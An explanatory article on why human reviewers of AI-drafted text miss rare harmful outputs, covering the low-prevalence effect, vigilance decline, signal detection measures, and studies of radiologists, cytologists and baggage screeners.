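# Why human reviewers miss rare harmful AI outputs: low prevalence, declining vigilance and the design of spot checks

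## The reviewer's task and how its success is measured

Organisations that let AI systems write to patients, customers or the public often have people read some of that text and stop anything that could do harm. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for this kind of human oversight where the stakes are high, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Harmful outputs are usually rare, though, and research on other inspection work suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are scarce. In the first experiment on this low-prevalence effect, misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People also tend to detect less the longer they keep watch. This vigilance decrement was noticed among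 radar operators in the Second World War, and Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory with his clock experiments of 1948.

In a hypothetical clinic, a language model drafts replies to patients' messages, and a physician reads each draft before it goes out. She either passes the draft or flags it for correction. Over some months she reads 10,000 drafts, of which 100, or 1%, would harm a patient who followed them, for example by giving a wrong dose or leaving out a warning. Real physicians did a similar task in a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), reviewing AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

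Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are truly harmful, here 1%. That is high compared with some established screening work. Breast cancer screening in North America involves three or four cancers per 1,000 women (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Nobody knows the true rate of weapons in airport luggage, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of one gun per 116,394 screenings. For AI output, the rate depends on the product and on what counts as harmful. OpenAI used at least about 200,000 conversations per model to estimate how often its models misbehaved in real use, and a sample that large makes sense only if some of the faults are very rare.

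### Four results of a decision

If the physician flags a harmful draft, she scores a hit; if she passes it, a miss. Flagging a harmless draft is a false alarm. Passing a harmless draft is a "correct rejection", a laboratory term that reads oddly here, since what she rejects is the idea that something is wrong and not the draft. If she catches 90% of the harmful drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, her 10,000 decisions fall out like this:

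| | Harmful drafts (100) | Harmless drafts (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| She flags the draft | 90 hits | 990 false alarms |
| She passes the draft | 10 misses | 8,910 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of harmful drafts. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless drafts. Because each rate has its own denominator, a change in prevalence alters neither unless the reviewer's behaviour also changes. The share of her flags that are correct, however, does depend on prevalence. She is a fairly good reviewer, but only 90 of her 1,080 flags, about 8%, are correct.

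In ordinary operation the clinic sees only 1,080 flagged drafts and 8,920 passed ones. Rechecking the flagged drafts separates hits from false alarms, but the ten misses are among the passed drafts, which nobody reads again. Wolfe describes the same problem in radiology, where a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic and the experimenter never learns of the error. Measuring a hit rate therefore always requires a special arrangement in which somebody already knows the right answers.

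Establishing the right answers is not simple. Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. Langer and colleagues argue that when AI output is unfair rather than plainly wrong, one must choose a standard of fairness before counting errors against it. Long outputs are also harder to score, because a single draft may contain two faults, and the physician may spot one, miss the other and object to a sentence that was fine. Wolfe makes this point about cervical smears, where one slide can yield a hit, a miss and a false alarm, and researchers use extended methods that score each location. A reviewer who flags the whole draft may also be right by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which the overseers were language models, not people, therefore records separately whether an overseer that scored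 a hit by rejecting a faulty recommendation also named the requirement that the recommendation violated.

### Watching for a signal and searching an item

Researchers have studied rare targets with two different tasks, and it is easy to apply a result from one to the other without noticing. In a vigilance task, the observer monitors a stream for signals that appear and disappear on their own. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one version, in which a screen shows 410 letters one at a time, each for 400 milliseconds, with a gap of 1.5 seconds between them. The observer presses a button only on seeing an X that follows an A, which happens 40 times in about a quarter of an hour. The observer has no button for reporting that a target is absent, and anyone who misses a target by looking away cannot go back to it. Radar and sonar operators face much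 the same problem.

In the usual visual search experiment, the picture stays on the screen until the observer decides whether it contains a target. Wolfe notes that screening experts also keep the image up until they choose to move on. Searchers can therefore miss a target by quitting before they reach it, an error with no obvious counterpart in the letter task. Radiology researchers have used eye tracking to sort misses by how long the reader looked at the tumour. Sometimes the reader's eyes never land on it, sometimes they rest on it for less than about half a second, and sometimes the reader studies it at length and still dismisses it.

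The physician's job is a search. The draft stays available, so she can reread it and check it against the patient's record, or she can skim the opening lines and click. She may miss a wrong dose in the last paragraph because she never read that far, or because she read it and found it plausible. Most review of written AI output has this form. Someone who watches an AI agent's actions live on a screen and cannot pause them is closer to the radar operator. Other tasks fall in between, such as the experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in the 1960s that Becker and colleagues describe. Arrays of circles replaced one another at a fixed pace, and observers responded only when one circle was slightly larger than the rest. They could stop examining an array early, but they could not make the next one come sooner.

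Vigilance researchers mostly track how detection changes with time on task, whereas prevalence researchers compare conditions with many and few targets. Declining alertness cannot fully explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* cites experiments that mixed a common and a rare target in the same session. An observer's alertness should be the same for both, yet people generally missed the rare target more often. A remedy for tiredness may therefore leave much of the prevalence problem unsolved.

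### Separating skill from readiness to flag

A hit rate of a quarter to a third, like that of the physicians in Biro's study, has at least two possible explanations. The reviewers may have been unable to tell the faulty messages from the good ones, or they may have noticed something odd in many of the faulty ones but not thought it enough to act on. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by using the false alarm rate along with the hit rate.

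The theory supposes that each draft leaves the physician with some impression of how wrong it looks, which one can picture as a number on a scale. Harmful drafts tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, because a correct dose can look strange in an unusual case and a wrong one can look routine. She flags a draft when its number exceeds a cut-off. Her results then depend on how far apart the two groups lie and on where she puts the cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

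d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point on the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Nine tenths lies to the left of 1.28, so z(0.9) = 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(0.1) = −1.28. In Excel the function is NORMSINV.

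The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is discriminability, the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the reviewer cannot tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. The second measure, the criterion c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point where the two curves cross. A c of 0 means the reviewer has no bias either way, a positive c means they are reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they are eager to. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but in medicine, as Wolfe points out, that word means the hit rate. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

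For the physician with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56, and c = 0. Now suppose that months of harmless drafts make her more reluctant to flag, so that c rises to 0.8 while her ability to tell good drafts from bad stays as it was. Rearranging the formulas gives her new rates:

z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c = 1.28 − 0.8 = 0.48, a hit rate of about 68.5%

z(false alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c = −1.28 − 0.8 = −2.08, a false alarm rate of about 1.9%

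Her miss rate has risen from 10% to about 31.5%, although her skill has not changed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that rarity changes performance mainly by moving the criterion, with less effect on d′.

The remedy depends on whether reviewers miss errors because of poor discriminability (d′) or because of response bias (the criterion). Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors were losing discriminability. Better training in pharmacology might raise the physician's d′, but it would do less for a physician who already notices that a dose looks odd and lets it go.

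Small differences in d′ between reviewers, or between months, deserve little weight, because the measure rests on assumptions that may not hold. The formula assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. If the spreads differ, d′ can change when only the cut-off has moved. Harmful drafts probably do vary more than harmless ones, since they range from a tenfold overdose to a missing caveat. The analyst cannot check this from yes-or-no decisions, but can if the physician rates her suspicion of each draft from 1 to 6, because every step on the scale serves as a separate cut-off. *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research (Gawron, 2019), lists an older objection from Donald Broadbent, who in 1971 doubted that an observer can arrange all the evidence along a single dimension. His doubt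 seems fair where one reader must look for wrong doses, privacy breaches and insults at once.

A reviewer who catches ten harmful drafts out of ten has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix, the log-linear correction, is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of harmful and harmless items, before calculating the rates. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

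### Why overall accuracy misleads

At low prevalence, the percentage of correct decisions is a nearly useless measure of a reviewer's performance, though it is the obvious one. If 100 of 10,000 drafts are harmful, a physician who approves every draft unread is right 9,900 times and scores 99%. A physician who catches 90 of the harmful drafts but wrongly flags 990 safe ones scores 90%.

This happens because accuracy weights each type of item by how common it is. If p is the prevalence, accuracy equals p × (hit rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false alarm rate). With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, this reduces to 0.5 + (hit rate − false alarm rate)/2, the form given in a University of Birmingham handout, and misses and false alarms count equally. At 1% prevalence, the harmless items carry 99 times the weight of the harmful ones. When the physician's criterion rises to 0.8, her accuracy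 on an evenly balanced set of drafts would fall from 90% to about 83%. On her real stream it rises to almost 98%, so a manager who watches that figure will think she has improved.

Gawron gives the theory's formula for the best cut-off, a likelihood ratio called β. A reviewer using this cut-off flags a draft when its appearance is at least β times as probable for a harmful draft as for a harmless one.

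best β = (share harmless / share harmful) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If all errors are equally bad and all correct decisions equally good, the second fraction is 1, and at 1% prevalence the best β is 99. Under the equal-spread assumption, the natural logarithm of β equals c × d′, so this physician's best criterion is 4.60/2.56, or about 1.8. With that criterion, she would reach the highest accuracy her skill allows but miss about 70 of the 100 harmful drafts.

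| Reviewer's policy | Harmful drafts missed (of 100) | Harmless drafts flagged (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 10 | 990 | 90.0% |
| c = 0.8 | about 32 | about 185 | 97.8% |
| c = 1.8, the most accurate | about 70 | about 10 | 99.2% |
| Passes everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

The same formula also gives the stakes implied by a reviewer's criterion. A reviewer who holds c at 0 in this stream is acting as if the stakes on a harmful draft (the value of a hit plus the harm of a miss) were 99 times those on a harmless one. At c = 0.8, the ratio is about 13. Which ratio is closer to the truth depends on how much a wrong dose harms a patient and how much a needless correction burdens the clinic, neither of which can be determined from the review data.

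A hit rate by itself is misleading in the other direction, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. *Beyond Accuracy* explains its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 58%. Together, these give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.3. Despite the nearly perfect hit rate, this d′ is lower than the physician's 2.56, which means poorer discrimination. An overseer with these rates would send back more than 5,700 good drafts in her clinic.

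## Why people miss more targets when targets are rare

Radiologists and baggage screeners miss many targets, but their error rates alone cannot show that rarity is the cause, because their work differs from a laboratory task in many other ways. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, changed how often targets appeared while keeping the task the same. Twelve observers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects on a noisy background, a little like X-rays of luggage. They received feedback on their answers and played for points. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. They also became much quicker to report that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

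Such experiments are laborious, since the 2,000 pictures in the 1% condition contain only 20 tools, but others have given similar results. In 2007 Wolfe and several co-authors switched to realistic X-ray images of luggage and recorded a 46% miss rate at low prevalence. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, put the miss rate at 30–40% when targets appear on 1–2% of trials. They tried separating the search in space or in time, but this did not help.

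### Demanding more evidence and stopping sooner

Wolfe and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people who keep finding nothing spend less and less time on each picture, until they tend to give up before they would normally have found a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his co-authors tried seven remedies in 2007, and the only one that raised detection was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Forcing people to slow down was among the remedies that failed, which suggests that giving up too early is not the whole explanation.

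In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) used very common targets to test whether people grow fast and careless with whichever answer they give most often. If so, "present" answers should become hasty. In a simulated baggage search with a target on 98% of trials, false alarms rose, but "present" answers came no faster. In another experiment, prevalence fell gradually from 100% to zero over 500 trials. The searchers' criterion and the time they took to declare a bag empty followed the prevalence, but their d′ and the time they took to report a target did not change.

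Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that when targets become rare, a searcher demands more evidence before accepting an object as a target and also quits sooner. In their account, she inspects the objects in an image one at a time and decides whether each is a target. The evidence she demands is a criterion like the one in signal detection theory, except that it applies to each object rather than to the whole image. If she has accepted no object when her search time reaches her quitting threshold, she answers "absent".

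A hypothetical example shows how the two changes combine. Suppose a searcher reaches 95% of the targets before she stops and recognises 95% of those she reaches. She finds about 90% of all targets (0.95 × 0.95). If she reaches only 80% when targets are rare, and recognises only 85% of those, she finds 68%. Making her search as thoroughly as before would raise this to 81%. The rest of the drop from 90% would come from targets she inspected and dismissed.

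The quitting threshold also depends on how quickly people tend to find targets. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which a computer tracked people's eyes and secretly added a target to the display partway through a search. This let the experimenters control how long targets took to find without changing how they looked. When targets tended to turn up after two seconds, people gave up on displays with no target more than three seconds, or 25%, sooner than in a control experiment where targets weren't added mid-search. They also looked at fewer objects before giving up than people whose targets turned up after four seconds. This suggests that reviewers who usually find harmful outputs quickly and easily will spend less time looking for the difficult ones, whatever the overall prevalence.

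### Targets that people look at and still miss

Eye-tracking studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that radiologists never looked at the area around the tumour for more than a third of the cancers they missed. The same paper cites laboratory work by Peltier and Becker for the claim that such incomplete searches also cause most misses of rare targets, as we would expect if people quit searching early.

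Much evidence also points to causes other than quitting the search early. *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from CREST, a British centre for security research, notes that observers often look straight at a rare target and fail to identify it. In Solman, Hickey and Smilek's *Comparing target detection errors in visual search and manually-assisted search* (2014), people searched through heaps of items that they could move with a computer mouse. They often moved the target itself without noticing, and did so more when targets were rare. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) combined eye tracking with tasks in which pictures flash up one after another, so observers do not set the pace and have little room to quit early. The paper traces at least some of the misses to perception.

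In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, observers watched a continuous display, so there were no separate images to give up on. They responded when they saw a target and never had to declare that nothing was there, but they still missed a given type of target more often when it was the rarer of two types. Similarly, in the title of their 2024 paper, Becker and colleagues attribute the effect to activation thresholds (roughly, how much evidence an object needs before it counts as a target) and not to quitting thresholds.

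These findings fit the part of Wolfe and Van Wert's account that concerns evidence, but they are harder to reconcile with any claim that people simply stop too soon. The criterion explanation also has a problem, because a stricter criterion should reduce false alarms along with hits, and in the continuous task the target rate had no such effect on false alarms. The experimenters suggest that part of the usual change in false alarms comes from guessing. A searcher who is unsure about an image may reason that most images have contained a target, so this one probably does. The continuous task has no separate images, so searchers can't guess this way.

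*Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) provides evidence of such guessing. In difficult searches, participants reported targets faster when targets were common, and their answers followed a similar pattern in an experiment with no targets at all. The two-threshold account, as Wolfe and Van Wert stated it, does not allow for guessing, because it assumes that people always answer "absent" when they end a search without finding a target. The difference hardly matters when targets are rare, because an educated guess would be "absent" anyway.

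### Are the misses only slips of the finger?

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed a more benign explanation, that people may see the target but respond too quickly. Someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again even as she notices the target. If so, she should be able to correct the error if given the chance.

Twenty young adults looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, with 3 to 18 objects in each display. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays in a block, and the searchers knew roughly how common tools would be. Half of the searchers could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer. Nobody received feedback.

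| Displays with a tool | Misses in the group without a correction key | Misses in the group with the key, before corrections | The same group, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, people who could correct their answers fixed well over half of their misses, and 94% of all corrections were of misses. The group without the correction key also behaved as if they had noticed some of their errors. After missing a rare tool, they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the next display than on the one before the tool, although they got no feedback about the miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves.

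That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Misses in the group with the key rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people a statistical test can easily fail to detect a difference of that size. False alarms in the same group fell from 0.80% of empty displays at 50% prevalence to 0.03% at 2%. Slips towards "absent" would cancel false alarms in about the same proportion as hits, so they might have reduced 0.80% to something like 0.6%. The much larger drop suggests that these searchers had also begun to demand more evidence. The percentages reflect only about eight false alarms at 50% prevalence and three at 2%, but the three came from almost ten times as many empty displays.

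Misses stayed fairly high even when Wolfe and his co-authors penalised very fast answers with what they called "speeding tickets". This was a problem for Fleck and Mitroff's account, since slower answers should have prevented slips. They replied that people may have been busy judging the time while they searched, or may have delayed the search to avoid the penalty. The enforced delay may also have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent".

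Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe responded in 2009 by offering a correction option in a harder task, a search for guns and knives in realistic images of luggage, and the prevalence effect remained. Their title, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, limits the finding to some types of target, and the two results are compatible. Slips account for many misses when the targets are easy to recognise and answers take a second or two, but for fewer when the target is hard to recognise. Fleck and Mitroff made a similar distinction, remarking that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and are unlikely to make errors of this kind. An undo button would help a physician who clicks through drafts at speed, but not with a wrong dose that she read and believed.

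### What 29 publications show together

The most complete review of the evidence is a meta-analysis that Caruso and colleagues published in July 2026. They screened 1,948 articles and included 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence condition, with targets on 1–30% of trials, and a medium-prevalence condition, with targets on 40–60%. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two conditions in standard deviations. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative result for the criterion means that people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

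For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). If criteria follow a bell curve, about 96% of people at low prevalence would have a criterion above the average at medium prevalence. Because g is measured in standard deviations, this does not mean that c itself rose by 1.80. For d′, g was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), so the studies together show no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things.

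The result for d′ also counts somewhat against early quitting as an explanation. If the invented searcher quits sooner but demands the same amount of evidence, so that she reaches 80% of targets instead of 95%, her hit rate falls from about 90% to 76%. If her false alarms fall in proportion to the objects she inspects, from 10% to about 8.5%, her measured d′ drops from about 2.6 to 2.1. Skipping part of an image would therefore look partly like a loss of skill. The interval for d′ allows a small drop of this kind at low prevalence, but a large drop in most studies should have shown up.

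Caruso and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether feedback affects the size of the criterion shift. The shift was 0.97 larger on the same scale in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. That difference is more than half the size of the average effect, but it is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback summarized at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication.

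The proposed mechanism is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, and each confirmation strengthens the expectation that the next image will be empty too. Without feedback, searchers have only their own answers to go by, and may take a long run of "absent" answers as a sign that they are missing targets. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and matching unfamiliar faces in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even start to accept more doubtful cases as targets, which is called prevalence-induced concept change.

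The 7% and 30% miss rates from the 2005 experiment may not apply to a workplace, because the observers had feedback, while a physician in a clinic rarely learns whether she was right. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for such settings. Still, Fleck and Mitroff found that the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% without feedback. They had told their searchers how rare the tools would be, which may have created the same expectation as feedback does.

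The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. The larger and more precise studies found the smallest shifts, and a test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.013). This can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier reason, and they note that the range they would predict for a new study, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely below zero. The size is also uncertain because missing data left them able to use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. However, where the same people had done both conditions and the correlation between their scores was unknown, they treated the conditions as independent, which makes the effect look smaller. The estimate of 1.80 may well be too high, but it would take a great deal of unpublished contrary evidence to reduce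 it to zero.

### Targets rarer than one in a hundred

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets on 2–5% of trials, and none went below 1%, the minimum Caruso and colleagues set for inclusion. Within that range, the criterion shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence between the low- and high-prevalence conditions. Extrapolating this linear trend below 1% would be a mistake. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds less than one percentage point to the difference, so the trend predicts almost no further shift, even though targets become ten times as rare.

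Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got around the shortage of trials by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency reduced detection by about the same amount.

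The game is weak evidence about how people perform at work, because its players have nothing at stake and the rare items may have been harder to see, or just less familiar, than the common ones. But the study measured how often each kind of item appeared, which may be more useful than the overall share of bags containing something forbidden. Mitroff draws a parallel with mammography, where about 0.5–1% of cases involve cancer but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. Architectural distortions, for instance, appear in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. The clinic's 1% of harmful drafts likewise includes different kinds of error, such as wrong doses, missing warnings and mixed-up patient records. If the game is any guide, the physician will do worst on the kinds she almost never sees, even when her overall hit rate looks acceptable.

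### Why a stricter criterion can be the right choice

Even a perfectly rational observer would miss more targets when targets are rare, so the effect is not entirely a failing of human attention. A short derivation shows where the formula for the best cut-off comes from.

Place the midpoint between the two bell curves at zero, so that impressions of harmless drafts centre on −d′/2 and those of harmful drafts on +d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a draft that makes the impression x, dividing the height of the harmful curve by the height of the harmless one gives:

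exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = exp(x × d′)

This ratio says how strongly the impression itself points to harm. The physician should also take into account how common harmful drafts are. With prevalence p, the odds that this particular draft is harmful are:

odds of harm = p/(1 − p) × exp(x × d′)

Let w be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Flagging has the lower expected cost whenever w times these odds is greater than 1. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best place for the cut-off:

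best c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln w] / d′

When both errors cost the same, ln w is 0 and the formula reduces to c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. The best criterion is then 0 at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, with the physician's d′ of 2.56, the best criterion is again about 1.8, and a physician who uses it misses about 70% of the harmful drafts. For small p the numerator is close to −ln p, so the ideal observer's criterion also changes with the logarithm of frequency, as detection did in the airport game.

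The table gives the share of harmful drafts that this physician would miss if she always used the best criterion.

| Prevalence | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | A miss costs 10 times as much | A miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 34% | 9% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 70% | 35% |

If harmful drafts become ten times as rare, a reviewer must give a miss about ten times as much weight, relative to a needless flag, to keep her miss rate the same. If she keeps the weights she used on a balanced training set, she will miss a far larger share of harmful drafts in real work, even if she is just as careful and skilled as before. Her miss rate depends on the weights she acts on, and she may give misses far less weight than the clinic does if every needless flag takes up her time and leads to an argument with a colleague,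 while the harm from a miss falls on a patient she never hears about.

Stopping early can be sensible for the same reason. Suppose a searcher has covered four fifths of an image, would certainly have recognised a target there, and has found nothing. If half of all images contain a target, the chance that there is one in the last fifth is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. At 1% prevalence it is about 0.2%. Finishing the search takes the same effort but is roughly one eightieth as likely to turn up a target, so it is worthwhile only if a miss would do serious harm.

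The group without a correction key in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment allows a rough check of how closely real people follow the ideal. The group's average hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalence levels. The criterion was about 0.6 when half the displays contained a tool, 1.0 at a prevalence of 10% and 1.4 at 2%. If a miss and a false alarm had been equally bad, the best values would have been 0, 0.6 and 1.0. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only four to seven false alarms per block, but the searchers seem to have shifted their criterion by nearly as much as the ideal observer would. However, their criterion was above these best values at every prevalence level, when it should have been below them because the experimenters had said that it was imperative not to miss a tool.

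## Whether trained baggage screeners and radiologists miss rare targets too

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers without special training, and missing a tool harmed nobody. Radiologists have years of practice and know that a missed cancer may kill the patient, so they might search just as carefully when cancer is rare. Testing this takes a lot of work. Wolfe points out that radiologists rarely volunteer for ten dollars an hour and that they take a year to read thousands of cases. About 0.3% of breast screening cases have cancer, so a test with 50 cancers would need almost 17,000 cases.

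### Known cancers in a hospital's ordinary work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, avoided the problem by hiding test cases in real work. Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Some of the cancer images were taken a year or two before the diagnosis, and the original reader had reported nothing wrong although the tumour was visible in hindsight. The cases without cancer had at least two years of clean follow-up.

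The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and record. Over nine months, they added the cases to the regular mammogram workload of 14 breast radiologists at a large academic hospital, who had 5 to 30 years of experience. Each test case went to only one radiologist. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. They learned that a patient did not exist only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The added cancers raised the prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%.

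Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and half the cases now showed cancer.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic, while the six laboratory readers missed 12% on average. The cancers missed in the clinic were detectable, since seven of the 15 were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

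The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. Differences between the radiologists probably don't explain it either. Six radiologists took part in both phases and made 41% of the clinic readings, and the pattern held when the analysis included only their readings. It also held after the researchers removed laboratory readings of cases that the same radiologist had already seen in the clinic.

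The comparison does not separate the effect of prevalence from that of the setting. Evans and colleagues argue that lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because readers should have been more motivated there, where the patients seemed real. Tiredness during the three-hour laboratory session would also have narrowed the gap by increasing misses in the laboratory. However, a needless recall in the laboratory sends no healthy woman for further tests, so readers may have flagged more freely there for a reason unrelated to prevalence. The researchers considered a cleaner experiment impossible because clinicians would notice at once if even 10% of their screening cases had cancer.

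The error rates give a criterion, c, of about −0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the clinic, a shift in the expected direction. But d′ also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.4. If only the criterion had changed, by just enough to reduce false alarms from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen from 12% to only about 17%. The rest of the increase in misses might come from less thorough searching or the distractions of a working clinic. It might also be due to chance, because the 20% is based on only ten false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate in the clinic had been 12%, a change of criterion alone would have produced 27% misses.

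The criterion shifted little for such a large change in prevalence. In the laboratory, the readers' criterion was the best one for somebody who thinks a missed cancer is 1.7 times as bad as a needless recall. In the clinic, at 1% prevalence, the corresponding figure was about 80. If the radiologists had kept the laboratory weights and adjusted perfectly to the new prevalence, they would have missed more than 90% of the cancers. These figures depend on the equal-spread assumption, but they suggest that rarity moved the radiologists towards answering "normal" much less than full adjustment would have, and that this smaller shift produced the extra misses.

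Wolfe notes that the 30% miss rate falls within the 20–30% of cancers that ordinary screening is thought to miss, and he suggests that perhaps half of those errors come from low prevalence. That is a rough guess, since it attributes the whole gap between the clinic and the laboratory to prevalence and treats a deliberately subtle set of cancers as typical. The higher hit rate in the laboratory may also come with more false alarms. If that difference is real, then among 1,000 women with three cancers between them, the laboratory rates would find about half a cancer more and recall about 70 more healthy women, or about 130 additional recalls for each additional cancer.

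### Cytologists and newly trained security officers

In an earlier study, published in 2011, Evans, Wolfe and other colleagues tested cytologists, who examine cervical smears for abnormal cells. The experiment varied the prevalence but kept the task the same, so it avoids the main weakness of the mammography comparison. Groups in Boston and South Wales judged microscope photographs of cells. Abnormal cells appeared in half of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. The Boston group rated each photograph on a four-point scale, and the Welsh group also marked where the abnormality was.

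The table compares the professionals with the volunteers who searched for tools in the 2005 experiment. The last column converts the hit rates with the function z from the formula for d′, because a fall from 93% to 70% is not directly comparable with a fall from 73% to 58%.

| Observers | Prevalence when targets were rare | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses when targets were rare | Fall in z(hit rate) |
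|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools | 1% | 7% | 30% | 0.95 |
| Cytologists in Boston | 2% or 5% | 17% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Cytologists in South Wales | 2% or 5% | 27% | 42% | 0.41 |
| Breast radiologists | about 1% | 12% | 30% | 0.65 |

The two groups of cytologists saw different photographs, so the higher miss rates in South Wales don't show which group was better at the job. All three professional groups missed clearly more targets when targets were rare, but the increase on the z scale was smaller than the volunteers'. Expertise may have given the professionals some protection. The difference could also have arisen because the volunteers received feedback, which tends to enlarge the effect, and because the cytologists' rare targets were not as rare as the volunteers'.

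In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 airport security officers who had recently finished their training, and concluded that trained observers miss rare targets too. Because the officers were new, the result is better evidence about training than about long experience. CREST states more broadly that prevalence influences people regardless of their professional experience and amount of training. The evidence from cytologists and radiologists supports the claim that experts are affected too, but it does not show that the effect is the same size at every level of experience.

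Real screeners also flag items more often than the rarity of bombs suggests. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, point out that screeners look for liquids and other prohibited items as well as weapons. Many airports also insert fictitious threats into the scans, at a rate of 4% in one published study. Screeners therefore see targets more often than participants do in some of the experiments meant to imitate the job.

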